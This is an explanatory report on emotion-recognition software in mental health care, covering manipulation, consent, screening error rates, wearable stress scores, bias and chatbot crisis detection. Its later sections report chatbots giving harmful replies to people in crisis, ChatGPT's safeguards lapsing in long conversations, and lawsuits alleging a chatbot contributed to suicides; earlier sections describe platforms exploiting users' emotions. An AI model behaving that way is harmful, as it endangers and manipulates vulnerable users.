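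An app's goal may matter more for people with particular illnesses. Hollis cites earlier work pointing out that apps that encourage positivity conflict with the need of people with bipolar disorder, who usually need a stable mood. Such an app might congratulate them on feeling better every day for a fortnight, when the improvement could be the start of a manic episode.

### Using emotions to influence choices

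People influence each other's feelings and choices all the time, usually without harm. Farina gives the example of someone who has told a friend that they would like to run regularly but not alone. One morning, the friend texts to invite them for a run. The friend is open about their motive and is helping the person do something they already wanted to do. Drawing on the philosopher Michael Klenk, Farina says that manipulation occurs when an injustice gives someone feelings or other mental states that they would not otherwise have had. The person usually cannot see the manipulator's reasons, and the manipulator may be careless rather than malicious.

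Farina then describes how emotion recognition could make manipulation more effective. To get more of someone's time, a platform first learns which emotions keep them scrolling and which articles and videos make that person feel those emotions. If anger keeps them on the platform, it shows them something that has made them angry before, checks whether it worked, and adjusts. Since people use their emotions to judge what matters to them, the platform interferes with their judgement as well as taking up their time.

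The argument holds only if the software is reasonably accurate, at least for some people some of the time. This implies that fixing the problem of wrong readings would make manipulation easier. Farina claims only that such manipulation is possible in some cases. Farina also accepts that people may want to be influenced, for example by a warning when an emotion has become too intense for them to control.

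In *On manipulation by emotional AI*, Vian Bakir and colleagues studied whether the UK public shares this concern. In 2021 they ran ten online focus groups with 46 people, including separate groups for younger adults, people over 65, disabled people and people from ethnic minorities. A moderator took each group through a story that featured emotion recognition in everyday settings, such as a hire car, a bus station and a music service. Participants saw one good and one bad outcome for each technology. The moderators did not set out to ask about manipulation.

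Participants raised concerns about autonomy mainly when discussing social media, in a story that featured a fake video of David Attenborough, and a toy dinosaur that responded to a child's face and voice. One man said of human emotion, "It's not supposed to be manipulated by someone else." Another participant suspected that the toy would look for signs of a child struggling with reading so that it could "push another product". A woman thought the toy's reports could make parents feel inadequate.

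Participants feared that companies would secretly exploit emotional weaknesses, and that a stream of emotive content would damage people's ability to think rationally. They talked mostly about the effect on others, such as an aunt who had refused a Covid vaccine after reading Facebook posts. A few younger participants had noticed it in themselves, including one who had caught themselves repeating something from Facebook without thinking. Participants also saw benefits, including fun, more relevant content and help for busy parents.

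Bakir and colleagues then commissioned a representative online survey of 2,068 UK adults in summer 2022. It covered ten uses of emotional AI. The table shows the results for the two that dealt with manipulation.

| Use and aspect | Comfortable | Don't know | Uncomfortable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake videos and automated accounts used to promote political and social causes | 19% | 22% | 59% |
| The same tools making it harder to know what is real | 9% | 19% | 72% |
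| The same tools making it harder to know what is really popular | 7% | 21% | 73% |
| Toys that respond to a child's emotions, as something fun | 38% | 28% | 34% |
| What such a toy might say to a child or advise | 13% | 24% | 63% |
| Where the toy's emotion data might go, such as to advertisers | 9% | 22% | 68% |

Age made the biggest difference. Among people aged 25 to 34, 34% were comfortable with using the fake videos and automated accounts for political and social causes, compared with 5% of those aged 75 or over.

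These figures are good evidence that the idea of emotional manipulation makes many people uneasy, but they can't show how many would worry about a mood tracker. The questions about fake videos and automated accounts describe ways of spreading emotional messages, and do not mention software that reads emotions. The toy does read emotions, but it is for children. The survey also asked people whether they agreed with statements beginning "I would have concerns", which probably drew agreement from some who had never thought about the subject.

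The results also do not show that the manipulation works. Bakir and colleagues consider that question largely unresolved, especially for systems that use faces, voices or body signals. They cite experiments run with Meta during the 2020 US election, in which researchers changed what people saw in their feeds for three months. The changes greatly affected what people did online but had no measurable effect on the political attitudes tested. However, those experiments changed which content people saw, and an offer timed to a person's mood might have a different effect. It also takes less persuasion to sell someone a subscription when they feel low than to change their politics.

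The suspicion about the toy also applies to mental health apps. A company that tells people they are stressed and sells a course for stress has a reason to find stress. It can find more without lying, by slightly lowering the threshold for an alert. Users would find this hard to detect, particularly if being told they were stressed made them feel more stressed.

### Whether tracking gives patients more control

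Supporters of mood tracking often argue that it gives patients more control, and some evidence supports this. Some people with bipolar disorder use their mood records to act on early warning signs. Hollis cites research in which people with bipolar disorder or multiple sclerosis felt more in control of a worrying condition when they tracked it. Feeling in control can be valuable in itself, but it doesn't give patients a say in their treatment. The clinic may still make every decision, even when a patient understands their illness much better.

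Patients may also want less choice than designers assume. *Personalised Recommendations in Mental Health Apps* (Pieritz, Khwaja and colleagues, 2021) describes a week-long experiment with 218 people using Foundations, an app with 102 activities for stress and well-being. Some participants, chosen at random, received a recommended activity by email every day. Others received only a reminder to use the app and chose their own activities, although the app's home screen also showed recommendations.

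Participants said they preferred guidance, but a mixture of free choice and recommendations led to more use of the app. They also strongly preferred filling in a questionnaire to sharing data from their phones, but this made no difference to how much they used the app. People's stated preferences are therefore an imperfect guide to how they use an app. More use does not prove more autonomy, since a manipulative app could also get people to use it more.

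Asking for guidance is compatible with autonomy as long as people can ignore it, and everyone in this study could. But they could not judge how much the advice was worth, because the researchers had told them it was based on their personality when the activities were not personalised. The deception was necessary for the experiment, because real recommendations might have suited some people better than others. In a commercial app, the same deception would undermine the informed choice that makes following advice autonomous. Some of the researchers worked for Koa Health, which makes Foundations. No one in the study was pressed to accept treatment.

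### Agreeing in advance to be warned about

The best argument that tracking can increase autonomy involves an illness that temporarily changes what a person wants. Suppose a woman with bipolar disorder has twice spent her savings while manic. Both times she felt wonderful and saw no reason to get help. While well, she sets up her phone to alert her brother if she sleeps far less than usual for three nights in a row. She asks him to call her first, and to call her psychiatrist only if he still thinks she is becoming ill.

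Philosophers call such an arrangement a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The woman gives up some control over what her brother learns in exchange for control over what happens when she is ill. On Farina's account, this can make her more autonomous, because mania makes it harder for her to consider whether an urge to spend money fits with what she cares about. The alert brings in help that she chose for that situation.

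The difficulty comes when the alert goes off and she tells her brother to mind his own business. If he acts anyway, he overrides what she wants now because of what she wanted in the spring. There is a strong case for giving her earlier decision more weight, because she made it calmly, knew what her episodes were like and expected to object. But she may not be manic. She may have a new job or a new boyfriend, or she may have reconsidered the arrangement. Three nights of short sleep are consistent with any of these explanations, as well as with mania, so the phone's data can't establish which is right.

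How much this matters depends on what the alert leads to. An unnecessary phone call from her brother means an awkward five minutes, so she can reasonably agree to it even if many alerts are mistaken. An agreement that sent her straight to hospital would need much better evidence. Over time, she may also start to hide her feelings from her brother, including the ones she wanted him to notice, if he comes to treat every burst of enthusiasm or anger as a symptom.

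According to Bakir and colleagues, persuasion without manipulation requires that people have enough accurate information and choose freely, without threats or incentives. To be informed, the woman would need to know which data the phone uses, what else someone could infer from them, how often the alert is likely to be wrong and who besides her brother will see it.

For the agreement to be her own, she should also choose the person, the warning signs and the response. She needs to be able to change or cancel it when she is well, and to decide beforehand what her brother should do if she tries to cancel it during an episode. Otherwise, either the agreement fails when she needs it or her brother has to make up a rule during the episode. The members of suicide peer support groups who wanted to name a trusted contact while thinking clearly were asking for something similar.

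### When pressure makes the choice someone else's

Whether someone freely agrees to emotion recognition depends on what happens if they refuse. Two people can therefore accept the same agreement, with identical sensors and wording, when only one of them has freely chosen it.

A psychiatrist who recommends the alert, explains why and accepts a refusal is giving advice. If the psychiatrist makes the alert a condition of leaving hospital, the patient may sign only to get out. The pressure can also be less obvious. Some people with bipolar disorder and psychosis already fear that services will use their data to detain them, and they may agree to tracking because a refusal might look like a symptom. A clinician can create this pressure without intending to, and to avoid it would have to tell patients plainly that refusing will not count against them.

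An insurer is more likely to offer money. Under Bakir and colleagues' definition, an incentive such as a subsidy is enough to make a choice unfree. This seems too strict for tracking, since it would rule out paying volunteers in most of the studies that measured how people feel about it. Most people can refuse a small discount. But if the insurer raises the ordinary price and offers the old one only to customers who accept monitoring, it is charging the others more for keeping their privacy. The same offer is also harder to refuse for people who are short of money, and some of them may have barely any choice.

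Workers may feel pressure to join an employer's emotion recognition scheme even when it is voluntary. They depend on their manager for pay and promotion, and if most of the team joins, those who don't are easy to spot. A worker with bipolar disorder may reveal something about their condition by refusing, and more by joining. Hiding participation from managers would help if workers believed it was hidden. Some laws restrict emotion recognition at work and in schools partly because consent is so doubtful in those settings.

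Parents differ from the others because they are supposed to make some decisions for their children. A mother who turns on distress alerts for her 13-year-old may be right to, but the reason is the child's safety, not autonomy. It would be misleading to call the arrangement an agreement because the child tapped "accept". Bakir and colleagues point out that under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, parents may guide their children, but children keep their own right to freedom of thought. A 17-year-old who has been through one episode of depression may be able to make the same kind of advance agreement as the woman with the brother, and may well choose an aunt or a friend to receive the alert. A parent who insists on being the contact has taken over the teenager's decision, even if the alert proves useful.

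## Wrong readings and misdiagnosis

Suppose a woman's mother has just died, and software on the woman's phone analyses her voice. The software might mislabel her flat tone as boredom. If it is part of a workplace scheme, it might correctly label her as sad but wrongly attribute the sadness to her job. Or it might report that she is "likely depressed", inferring an illness from ordinary grief.

Asking the woman how she feels and why would reveal that the software had misread both her emotion and its meaning. The depression label is harder to check, because a diagnosis depends on how long several symptoms have lasted and how much they interfere with someone's life. She could agree that she is sad and sleeping badly and still not know whether she has depression. Better emotion recognition would not solve this, because software that detected sadness perfectly and treated it as a sign of depression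 would still flag everyone who is grieving.

### Why no threshold removes both misses and false alarms

Software that screens for depression usually gives each person a score and flags everyone above a threshold. Its sensitivity is the share of people with depression that it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without depression that it does not flag.

The numbers below are illustrative and do not describe a real product. Of 10,000 users, 500 are depressed.

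| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| Specificity | 90% | 97% |
| Depressed people flagged | 400 | 300 |
| Depressed people missed | 100 | 200 |
| Other people wrongly flagged | 950 | 285 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 30% | about 51% |

At the looser threshold, most flags are wrong, even though the system correctly leaves 90% of users without depression unflagged. There are 19 of these users for every user with depression, so the 10% who are wrongly flagged outnumber the 80% of users with depression who are correctly flagged.

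The stricter threshold spares 665 people a false alarm but misses another 100 who are depressed. Because the scores of depressed people and others overlap, any threshold that eliminated one kind of error would produce many of the other. Some depressed people talk, sleep and move much like people who are well, and some people who are well have a terrible fortnight. To reduce both errors, the system needs information that separates the groups better, or someone has to check the flags and look for people it missed.

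The choice of threshold therefore depends on what happens after someone is flagged. In this example, the stricter threshold is better only if missing a depressed person does less harm than six or seven false alarms. The looser threshold is easy to defend if a flag leads to an optional questionnaire, since a false alarm then wastes only a few minutes, but it is much harder to defend if a flag could get someone detained.

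The same software's flags are more likely to be right where depression is more common. In a clinic where half of 10,000 patients were depressed, the looser threshold would produce 4,000 correct flags and 500 wrong ones, so 89% would be right. Repeated screening gives more people false alarms. If the system checked people every week and its errors were independent, about 65% of those without depression would get at least one false alarm within ten weeks. Real errors probably cluster in the same people, so fewer people would get a false alarm, but some would get them repeatedly.

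### Stress scores and felt stress

The best recent test of a consumer stress score comes from a Dutch project to build a warning system for depression in students. In *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*, Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues (2025) compared readings from a Garmin Vivosmart 4 watch with students' own reports. For 85 days, students wore the watch and answered four short surveys a day, rating "I feel stressed right now" from 1 to 7. The watch produced a stress score from 0 to 100 every three minutes, and the researchers averaged the scores over the half-hour around each survey. They had enough data from 730 students to analyse stress.

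The students' stress ratings and the watch's scores barely moved together. When a student's rating rose by one point, the watch's score rose by 0.49 points on average. Going from "not at all" stressed to "very much" therefore added about 3 points out of 100, while the average score was about 23 points higher in the evening than in the morning. The standardised link was 0.026, where 1 would mean that the two measures rose and fell in step. The researchers tried 15 ways of matching the watch data to the surveys and found a very weak link each time.

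Individual students also differed widely from this average. The model's estimates imply that for roughly a third of them, the watch's score tended to fall slightly when they felt more stressed. The watch did better on sleep, with a standardised link of 0.26 between hours slept and self-reported sleep quality. The link between tiredness and Garmin's "body battery" score was 0.08 in the expected direction.

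Like Fitbit's stress feature, Garmin's stress score may reflect any kind of arousal, pleasant or not. *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools*, a review of stress measurement in college students, describes a study by Van der Mee and colleagues in which Garmin's score was associated with positive moods of moderate and high intensity, but not with intense negative moods. The review also covers a study by Rosenbach and colleagues in which heart rate alone tracked self-reported stress better than Garmin's score did.

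The watch may still measure the body reasonably well. *Psychophysiological and Neurobiological Responses to Deception and Emotional Stimuli* cites earlier studies that found moderate to strong correlations between Garmin's score and standard measures of heart rate variability, especially at rest. If so, the mistake is mainly in calling the score "stress". Siepe and colleagues mention research in which the score stayed high for some time after a vaccination, even in people who noticed no side effects. Their bodies were under physiological stress, but they may not have felt stressed.

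Self-reports have weaknesses too. The students answered a single question about stress, and their average rating was only 2.4 out of 7, which left little variation to compare with the watch's scores. The project excluded people with moderate or severe depression, and four-fifths of the participants were women. The watch's software may also have made the comparison less reliable. About 57% of all scores fell between 0 and 25, Garmin's "resting" range, with a sharp cluster at 25. Siepe and colleagues speculate that Garmin designed the score this way to avoid telling people too often that they are stressed.

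These results are hard to compare with Oura's finding that 82% of its scores matched a burnout questionnaire. Oura's feature covers long-term strain, which may be easier to detect than a passing feeling. But the percentage can also be high because most volunteers fall into the same group. If 80% of them were not burnt out according to the questionnaire, a ring that never reported burnout would match it 80% of the time.

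Models trained on one person's data may work better than models based on group patterns. *Using sensors to monitor and predict momentary feelings* reports that the same sensor signal meant different things in different people, and that individual models predicted feelings significantly better than group models. However, an individual model needs many labelled examples from the person it is built for, and most of the people Singh and colleagues surveyed did not want to label their emotions every day.

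### Whether faces reveal emotions

In 2019, Lisa Feldman Barrett and four other scientists published a review of more than 1,000 studies of facial movements. They examined whether people reliably make the same expression when they feel a given emotion, whether that expression is specific to that emotion, and whether this holds across cultures. People scowled about 30% of the time when they were angry, which is more often than chance would predict, but they also scowled when they were concentrating or had a stomach ache. Software that labels every scowl "anger" would therefore miss most anger and mislabel many people as angry when they were only concentrating.

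Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and others replied that researchers had tested too narrow a theory. If people have many more than six emotions and express them with blends of movements, a poor match between six labels and six faces is not surprising. In 2021, Cowen and colleagues used a neural network to analyse 6 million videos from 144 countries and found that 16 types of facial expression tended to occur in similar situations, such as weddings or sporting events, around the world.

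That result is good evidence that expressions are not random. But the network learned its labels from human raters, and the researchers did not know what the people in the videos felt. Someone smiling at a wedding may be happy or may be hiding unhappiness. A 2021 meta-analysis by Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols addressed felt emotion more directly by pooling studies that recorded people's faces while they experienced an emotion. On average, the complete expression that basic-emotion theory predicts appeared in well under a quarter of cases.

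Both sides can therefore be partly right, because a pattern can hold across millions of videos and still be a poor guide to one person's expression at a given moment. In mental health care, the reading is usually of one patient. PsychiatryOnline's *Use of Emotion Recognition Tools in Psychiatry Said to Be Premature* (2022) covered software that purportedly infers emotional states from tiny facial movements on camera. Research since then gives clinicians little reason to treat a facial reading by itself as evidence of what a patient feels, let alone of an illness.

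### Depression detection in new groups of people

Models that detect depression often work well for the group they were trained on but less well for other people. Siepe and colleagues note that many studies in this field are small and suspect that some promising early results will not hold up in larger samples. They cite a 2025 study by Price and colleagues, who used records of physical movement to predict depressive symptoms in the general population and in a clinical sample. The predictions were slightly more accurate for the patients, but some were not significantly better than chance.

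In the voice study of nearly 15,000 adults that the American Psychiatric Association cites, Mazur and colleagues reported in 2025 that Kintsugi's tool had a sensitivity of about 71% and a specificity of about 74% against the PHQ-9. Applied to the illustrative 10,000 users, those rates would produce about 360 correct flags and 2,500 wrong ones, so about one flag in eight would be right. A larger share would be right in a clinic with many depressed patients. The PHQ-9 is itself a screening questionnaire and sometimes disagrees with clinical interviews, so even a flag that matches its result does not establish that someone has depression.

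The tool missed a smaller share of depressed women than of depressed men, but it wrongly flagged a larger share of women who were not depressed than of men who were not. Using one threshold for everyone had much the same effect as setting a looser threshold for women. Whether that counts as bias against women or against men depends on whether a false alarm or a missed case does more harm.

Race can affect how well a model detects depression. In 2024, Rai and colleagues compared Black and white Americans' depression scores with the language they used on social media. White people with more severe depression used "I" more often, but there was no such link among Black people. Models predicted depression fairly well in white people but poorly in Black people, even when trained only on posts by Black people. More diverse training data would not have been enough, because the signs the models relied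 on were weaker or absent in Black people's posts.

Also in 2024, Adler and colleagues found a similar problem in phone sensor data. Their model ranked some groups of people with depression as at lower risk than healthier groups, and the behaviours that predicted depression differed between demographic and economic groups. For example, staying at home all day can be a sign of withdrawal in an office worker but is normal for someone who works from home.

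Tests of face-reading software also found differences between groups. In 2018, Lauren Rhue ran official photographs of basketball players through two commercial systems. One consistently rated Black players as angrier than white players with similar smiles, and the other rated Black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous. Kim and colleagues tested four commercial systems in 2019 and again in 2020. All four were most accurate for young adults and least accurate for older adults, with little or no difference between men and women. These results show that software can be accurate on average and still misread particular groups. They do not give error rates for products sold in 2026, and Microsoft began withdrawing emotion recognition from its face software in 2022.

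Evidence on disability is thinner. Parkinson's disease can make the face still and the voice quiet and monotonous, which software may associate with depression. Roemmich raises the same concern about autistic people and others whose emotional expression is atypical. One survey participant said that masking neurodivergent behaviour would take "a massive amount of energy" and feared that the software would keep flagging them if they failed. Hutchinson and colleagues reported in 2020 that a model for judging the tone of text often rated sentences more negatively when they mentioned a disability. None of this shows how often current mental health tools misread disabled people, which a buyer would need to know.

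### What patients hope for and fear

*Emotion AI Use in U.S. Mental Healthcare* analyses written answers from 395 US adults. Many expected emotion AI to give wrong readings, but they also described misdiagnosis by humans. After participants rated the health care scenarios in Roemmich and Andalibi's survey, the researchers asked how emotion AI could benefit or harm them and what other concerns they had, then sorted the answers into themes.

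*Data Subjects' Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace* (Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues, 2023) analyses the same survey's answers about work, also from 395 people. According to the University of Michigan School of Information, 289 of them were from the representative sample and 106 from the minoritized one.

The hopes and fears about health care fell into four areas.

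| Area | What people hoped for | What people feared |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and treatment | Faster, more accurate diagnosis that depends less on one clinician's opinion | Inaccurate or biased diagnosis, followed by the wrong treatment |
| The patient's own account | Easier disclosure, with an inference to support what the patient says | A machine that overrules the patient or replaces the conversation |
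| Risk of harm | Early detection of people who might hurt themselves or others | Software that mistakes ordinary feelings for danger |
| Use of the inferences | Better understanding of mental health by clinicians and researchers | Misuse by insurers and others, with less privacy and worse access to care |

In the survey answers quoted in Roemmich's thesis, hopes about diagnosis often came from bad experiences. One participant with ADHD said that the path to their diagnosis had been "arduous and oftentimes hindered by non-objective professionals". Another thought the software could notice what a doctor missed while writing notes. A participant who had experienced bias from doctors said that an unbiased program "couldn't be any worse". In the workplace part of the survey, the same person warned about systems that their makers had not programmed to consider race and culture. This is compatible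 with the earlier answer, which was about a program that really was unbiased.

Others expected the software to repeat human prejudice or add to it. One said that people express emotions differently across cultures, which could lead to wrong readings. Another worried about race and gender bias and thought a system might label people "unhealthy looking" because their appearance or behaviour did not fit its norms. A third said that people are bad at understanding how several identities combine in one person, so they could hardly program a computer to do it. Several doubted that a clinician would catch such mistakes, because the clinician might share the bias.

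It is hard for patients to open up when they expect not to be believed. One participant said the software could make them feel "seen" by backing up what they told a medical professional "who is not listening anyway". They still wanted a person to listen, and feared that talking to a chatbot for mental health support instead could leave them feeling "isolated, invisible".

An inference that helps a patient when it agrees with them can be just as persuasive when it disagrees, and some participants feared being overruled. One woman worried that doctors would "place complete confidence in software" and discount anything she said that did not support it. Another participant predicted that once such systems were widespread, "it will become very difficult to refute their diagnoses".

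Some participants thought that monitoring could keep severely ill people safe. Others imagined being angry about something and ending up "subjected to unnecessary help or even restraint". One expected the system to miss real intent to self-harm and to falsely flag someone else. A false alarm about danger could bring a police visit or involuntary commitment, so it can do much more harm than a wrong stress score.

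Participants feared misuse even if the inference was correct. They worried that providers would drop patients whom the software labeled "high risk", that insurers would use inferences to limit treatment, and that police could subpoena the data. One was concerned about the privacy of other people at home whose voices or faces a device might record. Corvite and colleagues similarly argue that some harms to workers would remain even if developers fixed inaccuracy and bias.

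Roemmich and colleagues conclude that emotion AI is an insufficient technical fix that may worsen existing problems in mental health care. Participants' answers support the first claim better than the second. They show that software alone would not give patients what they asked for, such as being listened to. The claim that it may worsen care is a prediction about systems that participants had only imagined. Participants were asked directly about benefits and harms, which probably prompted some answers of each kind. The thesis reports that fears were more common than hopes but gives no count for health care, so the answers can't show how widespread each view is.

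In a separate survey, Columbia University's School of Nursing asked a representative sample of 500 US adults about AI in mental health care generally. According to TechTarget's *Patients see potential benefits of AI in mental healthcare*, wrong diagnoses and inappropriate treatment were among the main concerns, though 49.3% thought AI was beneficial. Black participants and people with lower health literacy were more likely to think so, and women were less likely.

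### How a wrong label does harm

A wrong label can harm users before anyone else sees it, by making them doubt their own feelings. This is the best documented harm, but the evidence comes from Hollis and colleagues' experiment with the "stressed" label, which measured only short-term effects on how people judge themselves. Researchers would need to follow people for months to learn whether repeated wrong labels can make a healthy person ill or persuade someone with depression that they are fine. Showing users how uncertain a reading is might weaken the effect.

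A wrong label can lead to the wrong treatment if it reaches a clinician. A false alarm could result in an unnecessary prescription with side effects, while a falsely reassuring score could delay treatment. In 2021, Jacobs and colleagues asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for hypothetical patients, sometimes with a recommendation that the clinicians believed came from a machine-learning system. When the recommendation was wrong but came with a simple, easily understood explanation, clinicians chose worse treatments than they did on their own.

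That experiment showed that wrong advice from software can mislead professionals, but it did not involve emotion recognition or real patients. Wrong treatment because of an emotion inference is therefore still an anticipated harm. Being held responsible for errors may add to the pressure on clinicians. In the Columbia survey, 81.6% said the health care provider would be responsible for a misdiagnosis made with an AI tool. A clinician who expects that blame may check the software more carefully, or may follow it because ignoring a correct warning would look worse than accepting a false one.

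A label can also outlast the mood that produced it. The grieving woman may feel better by the summer, but "likely depressed" could stay in her medical record for years, with no note of the threshold or of her mother's death. If she later reported chest pain, a doctor might put it down to anxiety. Attributing physical symptoms too readily to an existing psychiatric diagnosis is called diagnostic overshadowing. It is well documented for diagnoses made by people, and it is reasonable to expect the same error with an inference that looks like a diagnosis. However, the participants who feared that insurers or providers would hold such a record against them were describing what they expected and did not report that it had happened to them.

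Finally, a label can damage a person's credibility. If the woman says she is not depressed, a clinician may take her denial as a sign that she does not recognise her illness. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it "testimonial injustice" when prejudice leads a listener to believe someone less than they deserve. Karizat and colleagues found a similar prejudice in patent applications, which portrayed people with mental health conditions as unpredictable and unable to exercise agency. A product built on that assumption would give clinicians a reason to trust its reading over the patient's own account.

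Survey participants reported that human clinicians had already ignored or disbelieved them, whereas they only expected that emotion recognition results would be believed over their own accounts. The patients most likely to want a machine's support are often those least likely to be believed, and they would also find it hardest to get a wrong label removed.

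## Missed distress and the alerts that follow detection

People can dispute a false alarm, but they usually can't dispute a failure to detect their distress, because they get no message and may never learn that software was supposed to detect it.

A user in distress can be left without help because the software misses the distress or because nobody reads the alert. Suppose a student types to a chatbot late on a Friday night that their family would be better off without them. The software may treat this as ordinary sadness because the student never mentions suicide. Or it may classify the message correctly, which would count as a success in the developer's accuracy figures, but send the alert to a school inbox that nobody opens until Monday. Better software could fix the first failure, but the second needs somebody on duty at the weekend.

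Either failure does more damage if the student was relying on the system. Someone who believes that a clinic or an app would raise the alarm may put off calling a friend, or take the lack of an alert as a sign that things are not so bad. Some patients find monitoring reassuring, like the person with psychosis who said it would feel like "being watched over". Lee, Wright and colleagues (2025) interviewed 29 US adults with anxiety for *Artificial intelligence conversational agents in mental health*, and one worried that people would think an AI app was the only mental health support they needed.

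These remarks make false reassurance plausible, but they are not evidence that monitored people seek less help. Researchers do not seem to have tested this directly, for example by telling only some users that nobody is watching and then comparing how many in each group contact a doctor. Monitoring could also lead people to seek more help, if prompts from the software remind them that help exists.

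### How well chatbots recognise distress

Chatbots respond to explicit statements much better than to hints. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2026) gave five language models 2,046 messages from public mental health datasets. The messages covered six kinds of crisis, including suicidal thoughts, self-harm and acute anxiety. Another language model, which the researchers had checked against human experts, rated each reply from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate).

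Several models responded fairly reliably when someone disclosed a crisis openly. All five handled indirect or ambiguous signs poorly and often gave formulaic replies. GPT-5-nano and DeepSeek-v3.2 very rarely gave harmful answers, while GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and Grok 4 Fast did so much more often. Several of the five are small or fast versions, and stronger models were available by late 2026, so the results may understate what current chatbots can do.

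The test also gave the models each message without any history, so it could not show whether they would detect someone getting worse over an evening. Adding the history takes more than pasting earlier messages into one prompt. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, point out that this differs from a real conversation, partly because the model's own previous replies may be missing.

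A 2026 review, *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, describes a study in which McBain and colleagues had three older chatbots rate possible replies to suicidal people in 24 hypothetical scenarios. Lower scores meant closer agreement with experts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 36.7, better than trained mental health professionals. ChatGPT-4o scored 45.7, about the same as counsellors with master's degrees, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 54.5, similar to untrained school staff. All three rated replies as more appropriate than the experts did. The study did not test detection, because the scenarios, unlike the student's message, made clear that the person was suicidal.

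In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested which suicide-related questions chatbots will answer. In March 2026 they put 30 questions to five chatbots, 100 times each, through the public websites and again through the APIs that developers use to build other products. Clinicians had already graded the questions by how risky a direct answer would be.

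| Risk of answering | Direct answers on public websites | Direct answers through developer access |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 4.6% | 24.8% |
| High | 48.4% | 80.1% |
| All 30 questions | 62.2% | 77.4% |

These are not failure rates, because a direct answer is right when someone asks for advice about suicidal thoughts, and a chatbot can refuse a dangerous question without detecting the user's distress. The gap between the columns still matters for mental health apps, since many companies build theirs on these models. Cantor and colleagues tested developer access without added instructions, and they expect apps with their own safeguards to fall between the two columns.

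### OpenAI's own figures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. An automated grader judged that 91% of the updated GPT-5's replies complied with company policy in more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose conversations that models were likely to fail on, so the remaining 9% does not represent the failure rate in ordinary use. Judgments of compliance also vary, since the clinicians who rated replies for the company agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

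Long conversations have been a particular weakness. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. It also reported that the software that blocks dangerous content sometimes underestimated how serious that content was.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that by May 2026, safe responses in suicide and self-harm tests had improved by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. It does not give the starting rates, so the 50% improvement could be a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. Part of the change comes from "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in later chats. The notes make a gradual decline easier to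 spot, but with them OpenAI also stores more emotion data about people at their most vulnerable. It keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns.

All these percentages describe how ChatGPT replies. None of the three documents gives the share of people at serious risk whom the monitoring flags, so a reader cannot tell how often it misses someone. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of dangerous conversations, the same trade-off as in the depression screening example.

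### What the lawsuits allege

Families have sued OpenAI after suicides, and their complaints make two different accusations. One is that ChatGPT did not do enough to prevent a death, as a parent claims in *Another parent has filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI* (Washenko, 2026). The other is that the chatbot's design led to a death, as a mother alleges in CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, which may cover the same case. Perfect detection of distress would address the first accusation but not necessarily the second.

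The number of cases grew quickly in 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count eight suits by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in one week of October. The states accuse the company of various illegal activities, so their suits are not only about missed distress. That same week Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three suits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) describes a father's claim that dark philosophical discussions with ChatGPT led his 15-year-old son to kill himself. This may be the same death, and the father's case is one of 33 coordinated suits.

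These are allegations, and none of the reports describes a court finding that ChatGPT caused a death. Chat records can show what a person disclosed and how the software replied, but it is much harder to establish what would have happened if the reply had been different. One young woman whose case NPR covered had been treating an earlier ChatGPT model as her therapist before she killed herself in 2024, but that does not establish what part it played in her death. The lawsuits are also a poor guide to how often chatbots miss distress, because they depend on relatives finding the conversations and deciding to sue, and they leave out people who got help after talking to a chatbot.

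### Where an alert can fail

In a typical alert system, software detects a sign of distress and checks it against a threshold for seriousness, a person reviews the case, and someone contacts a relative or the emergency services. OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature follows most of this sequence, but it works only if the user has set it up and the nominated contact has accepted within a week.

Many users may not know that Trusted Contact exists. NPR's reporter, her editor and several other users had never received a notice about it, nor did a colleague who opened a new account. When the colleague asked ChatGPT about the feature, it suggested that she might be thinking of another app. The feature did not work in voice conversations at the time. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was "good" but gave no numbers.

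An alert depends on detection, so a student who only hints at suicide may not trigger one. If the software flags a conversation, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify their contact and suggests ways to reach out to that person first. The warning also gives someone who does not want help a chance to take back what they wrote or close the app.

The threshold has to be high enough for the reviewers to keep up. OpenAI describes them as "a small team of specially trained people" and aims to review each case in under an hour. NPR estimated that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. If a tenth of them had a trusted contact and crossed the threshold, the team would receive about 600 cases an hour, day and night. The team can therefore stay small only if few people enrol or if the threshold excludes most of these conversations, and either way the alerts would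 miss people in distress.

Reviewers can miss distress or see it where there is none, because they read what a person typed but cannot hear their voice or ask a question. OpenAI acknowledges that a notification may not reflect exactly what someone is experiencing.

The contact then receives a short email, text message or app notification, with a link to advice on how to talk about suicide. The alert doesn't include a transcript, so the contact has to guess how urgent the situation is. They may be asleep, or may read the message and not know what to do. Similar alerts go to parents of teenagers, but a parent may be the cause of the distress. If a girl is distressed because her father is violent, an alert to him could put her in more danger.

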